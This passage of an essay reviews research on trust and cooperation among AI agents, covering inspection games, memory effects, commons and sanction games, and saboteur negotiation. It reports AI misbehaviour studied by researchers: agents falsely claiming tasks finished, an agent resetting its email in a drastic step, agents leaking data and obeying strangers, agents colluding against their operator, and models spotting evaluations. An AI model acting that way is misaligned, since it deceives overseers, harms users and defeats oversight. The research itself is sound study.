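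A stake sets aside money that a small company might otherwise move or spend, so it partly addresses the judgment-proof problem. But the stake must be large enough to make precautions worthwhile. If Z could avoid the harm of 100 by spending 3, and doing so lowers its chance of losing the stake from 10% to 2%, the stake must be at least 37.5. A one-person business may not have that much to deposit, so large stakes could keep honest newcomers out.

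The stake also protects the delegator before anyone else. This procedure gives the shop's customers no right to challenge Z's work and no share of the money. If they discover the leak after the challenge period has ended, the contract has already paid Z, and the only consequence Tomašev and colleagues provide for is a lower reputation score. The customers would have to go to court, with the signed records as evidence.

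Before signing any contract, the delegator is supposed to split the job until each part has a result that somebody can verify. This suits programming, where tests can confirm that a page loads and takes bookings, but it misses the leak. Y's page works and Z's report on it is accurate, so both contracts pay out while the customers' phone numbers are on the web. Someone also has to check how the parts fit together, and Y has a reason to do that only if it has accepted liability for Z's work as well as its own.

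## Whether results from cooperative simulations transfer

Much of what researchers know about trust between AI agents comes from games like Chen's escape room, where no partner gains by failing. A company that wants to apply these results to agents with other owners could carry over three different things:

- **A way of measuring trust.** Chen did this by comparing a model with a memoryless copy of itself.
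- **An ability.** A model can learn from a partner's record how reliable the partner is, and act on what it has learned.
- **A policy.** An example is "check a proven partner less".

One of these can transfer without the others. For example, a driver who moves from France to Britain can still steer but has to drive on the other side of the road.

The measuring method probably transfers most easily, but a partner that works harder when it expects checks would complicate the comparison between a model with memory and its memoryless copy. The copy checks more, so it would get better work from the partner. An experimenter could avoid this by recording the partner's answers in one series of games and replaying them to both versions.

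### Why the policy might fail

Chen's agents could safely check their partner less because it followed a script. In the inspection game, however, a delegate with its own interests may work only because it expects checks, so checking it less can make it less reliable. The benefit of checking less therefore may not carry over to such a delegate.

This shows only that the policy can fail. Whether it does depends largely on how far the delegator cuts its inspections. In the inspection game with a fee of 10, the delegate works as long as the delegator inspects more than 20% of jobs. The four models in Chen's experiment that learned to trust cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. If a delegator starts by inspecting 60% of a newcomer's jobs, a 60% cut lowers the inspection rate to 24%, and the delegate keeps working. An 85% cut lowers it to 9%, and a delegate that knew this would shirk every time.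 Compared with the 60% cut, the 85% cut saves 0.15 per job in inspections but loses about 9 per job in fees for work the delegate never did.

Chen's game can't show this threshold because the partner is always right. The best number of checks is therefore zero, and the deeper cut in checks looks better.

Repetition or sanctions may keep a delegate reliable without checks if failures come to light some other way. Suppose customers' complaints expose 15% of the jobs on which the delegate shirked, and the delegator can then reclaim its fee. The delegator then needs to inspect only about 6% of jobs, so cutting inspections to 9% is safe. If complaints expose more than 20%, it can stop inspecting. Whether the policy transfers therefore depends partly on what else in the new setting exposes bad work.

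The objection also assumes that language models respond to repetition and sanctions as the theory predicts.

### Longer memories and less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested repeated play in four mixed-motive games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. Two or three copies of the same model played up to 500 rounds, knowing that another round was very likely, typically 99%. That probability is far higher than the one needed to sustain honesty in the repeated trust game. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

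Agents that saw no history mostly defected, and a short history usually raised cooperation sharply. With longer histories, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and, by the researchers' count, stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in four of the combinations.

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
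|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

This looks like the opposite of Chen's result, where models needed memory in order to trust, but the memories held different things. With Chen's scripted partner, a longer memory mostly held more favorable evidence. In the mixed-motive games, each agent's distrust becomes part of the record that the other reads. If one round in a hundred contains a stray defection, a two-round record includes at least one about 2% of the time, and an 80-round record about 55% of the time. An agent that retaliates adds another defection to the record.

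Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the record or its content caused the decline in cooperation. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested, so length alone can't explain the decline. Their agents may have been using the same ability as Chen's to read a record and act on it, but in a setting where doing so made things worse. The records also differed, since Chen's agents carried a running summary from game to game and Liu's saw every past move.

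Written reasoning often made the problem worse. In the game where reasoning reduced its cooperation most, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only its decision, but 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first. Liu and colleagues think that susceptible models focus on past defections and stop planning ahead. They retrained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, and its cooperation in the trust game with 80 rounds visible rose from 34.8% to 100%. But 98% of the reasoning that passed their filter ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have partly learned just to cooperate. A rival could easily exploit a model that cooperates whatever the record shows.

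The main experiment's results show that a long shared future isn't enough to keep language models cooperating. But all seven models in that experiment were open-weight, and Chen tested none of them, so the results don't show how GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 would behave over 500 rounds.

### From careless fishermen to free riders

Research on sanctions grew out of a simpler question, whether stronger models cooperate better. The answer has changed since 2024.

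That year, Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, in which agents share a resource that grows back, such as fish in a lake. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each agent privately decides how much to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to 100. If five agents take 10 each per round, they can fish for all 12 rounds and catch 600 in total. If each takes 20, they empty the lake in the first round and catch 100. The original game also lets agents talk between harvests.

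No model in the original study sustained the resource in more than 54% of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term consequences of taking too much. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger commercial models sustained the resource more often. These findings gave reason to expect that better reasoning would bring more cooperation.

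*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, June 2025) reported results that went against this expectation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among its members. With all seven in one pool, each token contributed returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Each agent therefore gains by giving nothing, although all of them do better if everyone gives everything than if no one gives.

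Before contributing, each agent also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to give another member one token or take three from them. The prompts didn't give the agents a goal. A "free rider" in the table is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution, of 20 | Free riders | Chose the group with sanctions | Average payoff per round |
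|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |

The bottom four rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other two models, but only some of them were free riders. On its medium setting, o3-mini had no free riders and always chose the group with sanctions.

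Sanctions also lowered earnings. Agents running o3-mini on its high setting contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens each per round if nobody had punished anyone, but they earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. In the human experiment that inspired this one, by contrast, nearly 93% of participants ended up in the group with sanctions, and contributions averaged 18.3. Giving agents the power to punish therefore doesn't guarantee that they will use it well enough to replace a delegator's checks.

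Also in 2025, Backmann and colleagues introduced MoralSim in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*. They set the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in moral scenarios where the most profitable choice was unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating someone's privacy. No tested model chose the ethical option consistently, and more capable models weren't generally more ethical. Models' behavior varied strongly with the game and with whether the agent's own survival was at stake. A company that tested its agent in only one of these games could easily misjudge the agent.

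By 2026, the newer models in CoopEval almost always defected unless the rules gave them a reason to cooperate. Many of GovSim's models seem to have overfished the lake because they didn't foresee the consequences, whereas later models may foresee them and take the larger share anyway. But self-interest doesn't explain every failure. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by it.

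Even within one game, a result may not hold when conditions change. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery write their own laws, with penalties, transfers and the power to expel members. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the whole group's chance of survival by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to feed everyone, the advantage disappeared. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted those laws down.

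### Knowing whom to trust and using it

Another objection to the transfer argument is that a model may still be able to recognise a bad partner even if it needs a new policy. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that separates recognition from policy.

Five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. A deal on a project needs four of the five votes, and one agent has the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. Each project has at least one deal that all four honest agents could accept, so they can always outvote the saboteur. After each negotiation, the agents score one another's trustworthiness, and only these scores carry over to the next.

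The agents' ability to identify a saboteur transferred well. In the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5–100% of assessments by the fifth project, depending on the model and the scoring method. But the scores alone didn't significantly raise the number of deals. Agents sometimes rejected a good offer from a partner they trusted because they hoped for a better one, or because they assumed the saboteur's vote had already blocked it.

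Sarker and colleagues then gave agents the same scores with instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting. The table shows how often Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in groups with one hard bargainer among the honest agents.

| How agents scored one another | Scores only | Same scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation score | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Fixed list of five behaviours | 37.0% | 65.0% |
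| The model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Agents without scores reached a deal 45.5% of the time. Agents given the instructions but a score of 0.5 for everyone did so 49.0% of the time, so most of the improvement depended on scores that differed. With random scores, the rate was 55.5%, which makes it less certain how much the scores' accuracy contributed.

The instructions helped much less elsewhere. In groups with two hard bargainers, Grok gained 3.5 to 8 points from the same scores, but these gains may have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok did, but the instructions did not significantly change how many deals it reached.

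The objection is therefore partly right. Models can detect an opponent in a setting quite unlike the escape room, but a delegator can't assume they will act sensibly on what they detect. The saboteur was also fairly easy to identify, because it tried to block every deal in public votes from the first project onwards instead of building up a good record first.

### Strangers and new situations

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that doing well on tests of social reasoning doesn't show that a model reasons well over a long interaction. One way to find out is to test agents with partners and in situations their designers have never seen.

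Entrants in the 2024 Concordia Contest developed agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then ranked the agents on new ones. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's five kinds of simulated situation: choosing a pub with friends, haggling, forming a state, organising workers and appearing on a reality show. Entrants wrote the software around a language model, such as its memory, but couldn't supply a better model of their own.

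Each agent played in two kinds of group. As a "resident", it and its copies formed the majority, joined by a few strangers, which tested whether its cooperation could survive newcomers who might not cooperate. As a "visitor", it was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved. Some agents did moderately well at negotiation, but they struggled when success required persuading others or enforcing a norm, two skills that agents need if sanctions are to replace checks.

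Smith and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent does well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain, so the contest's scores reveal little about whether an agent knows when to walk away, which matters to a delegator. A similar test of trust could let developers use honest partners to tune how an agent checks, then measure its losses with unfamiliar partners, some of whom cheat when nobody checks.

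### Agents in a live environment

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, instead gave six agents real tools with few restrictions. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, lasting memory, an email account and access to Discord. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, including cases where agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices on to one another.

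In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher approved a more drastic step, Ash reset its email setup, announced that the reset was complete and lost access to its mail. It had not properly verified that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not.

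Nobody rewarded these agents for lying, and Mirsky and colleagues rightly separate unreliability from strategic deception. But a delegator that believes a false report of success will record a success in both cases. If false reports fill the record, learning from it may increase the delegator's trust in a failing delegate.

Shapira and colleagues also report attacks that the agents withstood, and their timeline marks four case studies as defensive. They looked for examples of failure and didn't estimate rates, so the study can't show whether the agents more often gave in or resisted. They left out the security measures that the makers of the agents' software recommend, and people started most of the agents' actions. The study is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how agents usually treat one another.

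Agents can cooperate with one another against their operator's intent, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A benchmark that rewards only cooperation would score that behavior as a success.

### Why a simulation can mislead

Economists have had a similar debate about experiments with people. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) argue that behaviour in a laboratory depends on moral concerns, scrutiny, context, who takes part and the stakes, all of which may differ outside it. They cite List's work with sports-card dealers, who in the laboratory gave better cards to buyers who offered more. In the ordinary market, this link was much weaker among dealers with little reputation to protect. Someone who had seen only the laboratory results might have concluded that the dealers were naturally fair.

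Simulations with language models have similar problems. Experimenters often assign a role in a single sentence, and that sentence can decide the result, as it did for GPT-5.1 in the market for expert services. A working agent's instructions are usually longer and less clear about whose interests come first. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also points out that the original GovSim gave every agent the same role and rights. Dealings between a small shop and a large supplier are less equal.

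The stakes are also low, since a model that loses a coin or dies in an escape room loses nothing that lasts beyond the game. Even Project Deal, which used real goods, involved only small sums among colleagues. Results from people can't simply replace high-stakes tests of models, because human experts and GPT-5.1 responded so differently to the same market rules.

Leading models can also often tell evaluations from ordinary use, according to *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025). It is hard to say which way this distorts a trust experiment. A model that recognises a test of honesty may behave better than usual, while one that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may give the textbook answer and defect.

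If models recognise that they are being tested, this can distort some measures more than others. Chen compares two versions of a model, so any effect of recognition that is the same in both cancels out. The effect would remain in a simple rate, such as how often TRUSTFORK's orchestrators acted on contradicted advice.

### Whether more simple games would help

Some researchers who study cooperation between AI systems argue that more prisoner's dilemma experiments will add little. The game leaves out most of what makes real dealings difficult, and a model's choice may reflect the story used to present the game or material about the game in its training data. And if a model isn't good at pursuing a goal, it may cooperate only because it fails to recognize that defecting would serve that goal better, in which case its cooperation would be false reassurance about a later, more capable model.

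These researchers would rather study one property of an agent at a time, such as whether it keeps a promise that now goes against its interests, or how well it judges whether others can be trusted. They would measure each property in many different tasks, learn how that property affects groups of agents, and use whole simulations mainly to test the resulting predictions.

The best defense of simple games is that they let researchers isolate causes. Liu and colleagues could replace the agents' memories with others of the same length, and Sarker and colleagues could change the instructions without changing the trust scores. *Agents of Chaos* can't separate causes in this way. When Ash reset its email, the cause may have been the model, the missing tool, the researcher's persistence or all three.

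The reply supports games that change one thing at a time, but not counting how often another model defects. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because judging trustworthiness is one of the properties the critics want to study, and Chen used simple games to study it, as did Sarker and colleagues.

Chen notes that an interactive partner may produce different results. To test the transfer argument, an experimenter could keep the puzzles and coins from Chen's game but make agent D answer correctly only if a teammate had checked it in one of the last three games. A model that had learned only to check a proven partner less would stop checking, see D fail, resume checking and repeat the cycle. A model that had learned that D's reliability depended on recent checks would settle on checking every third game.
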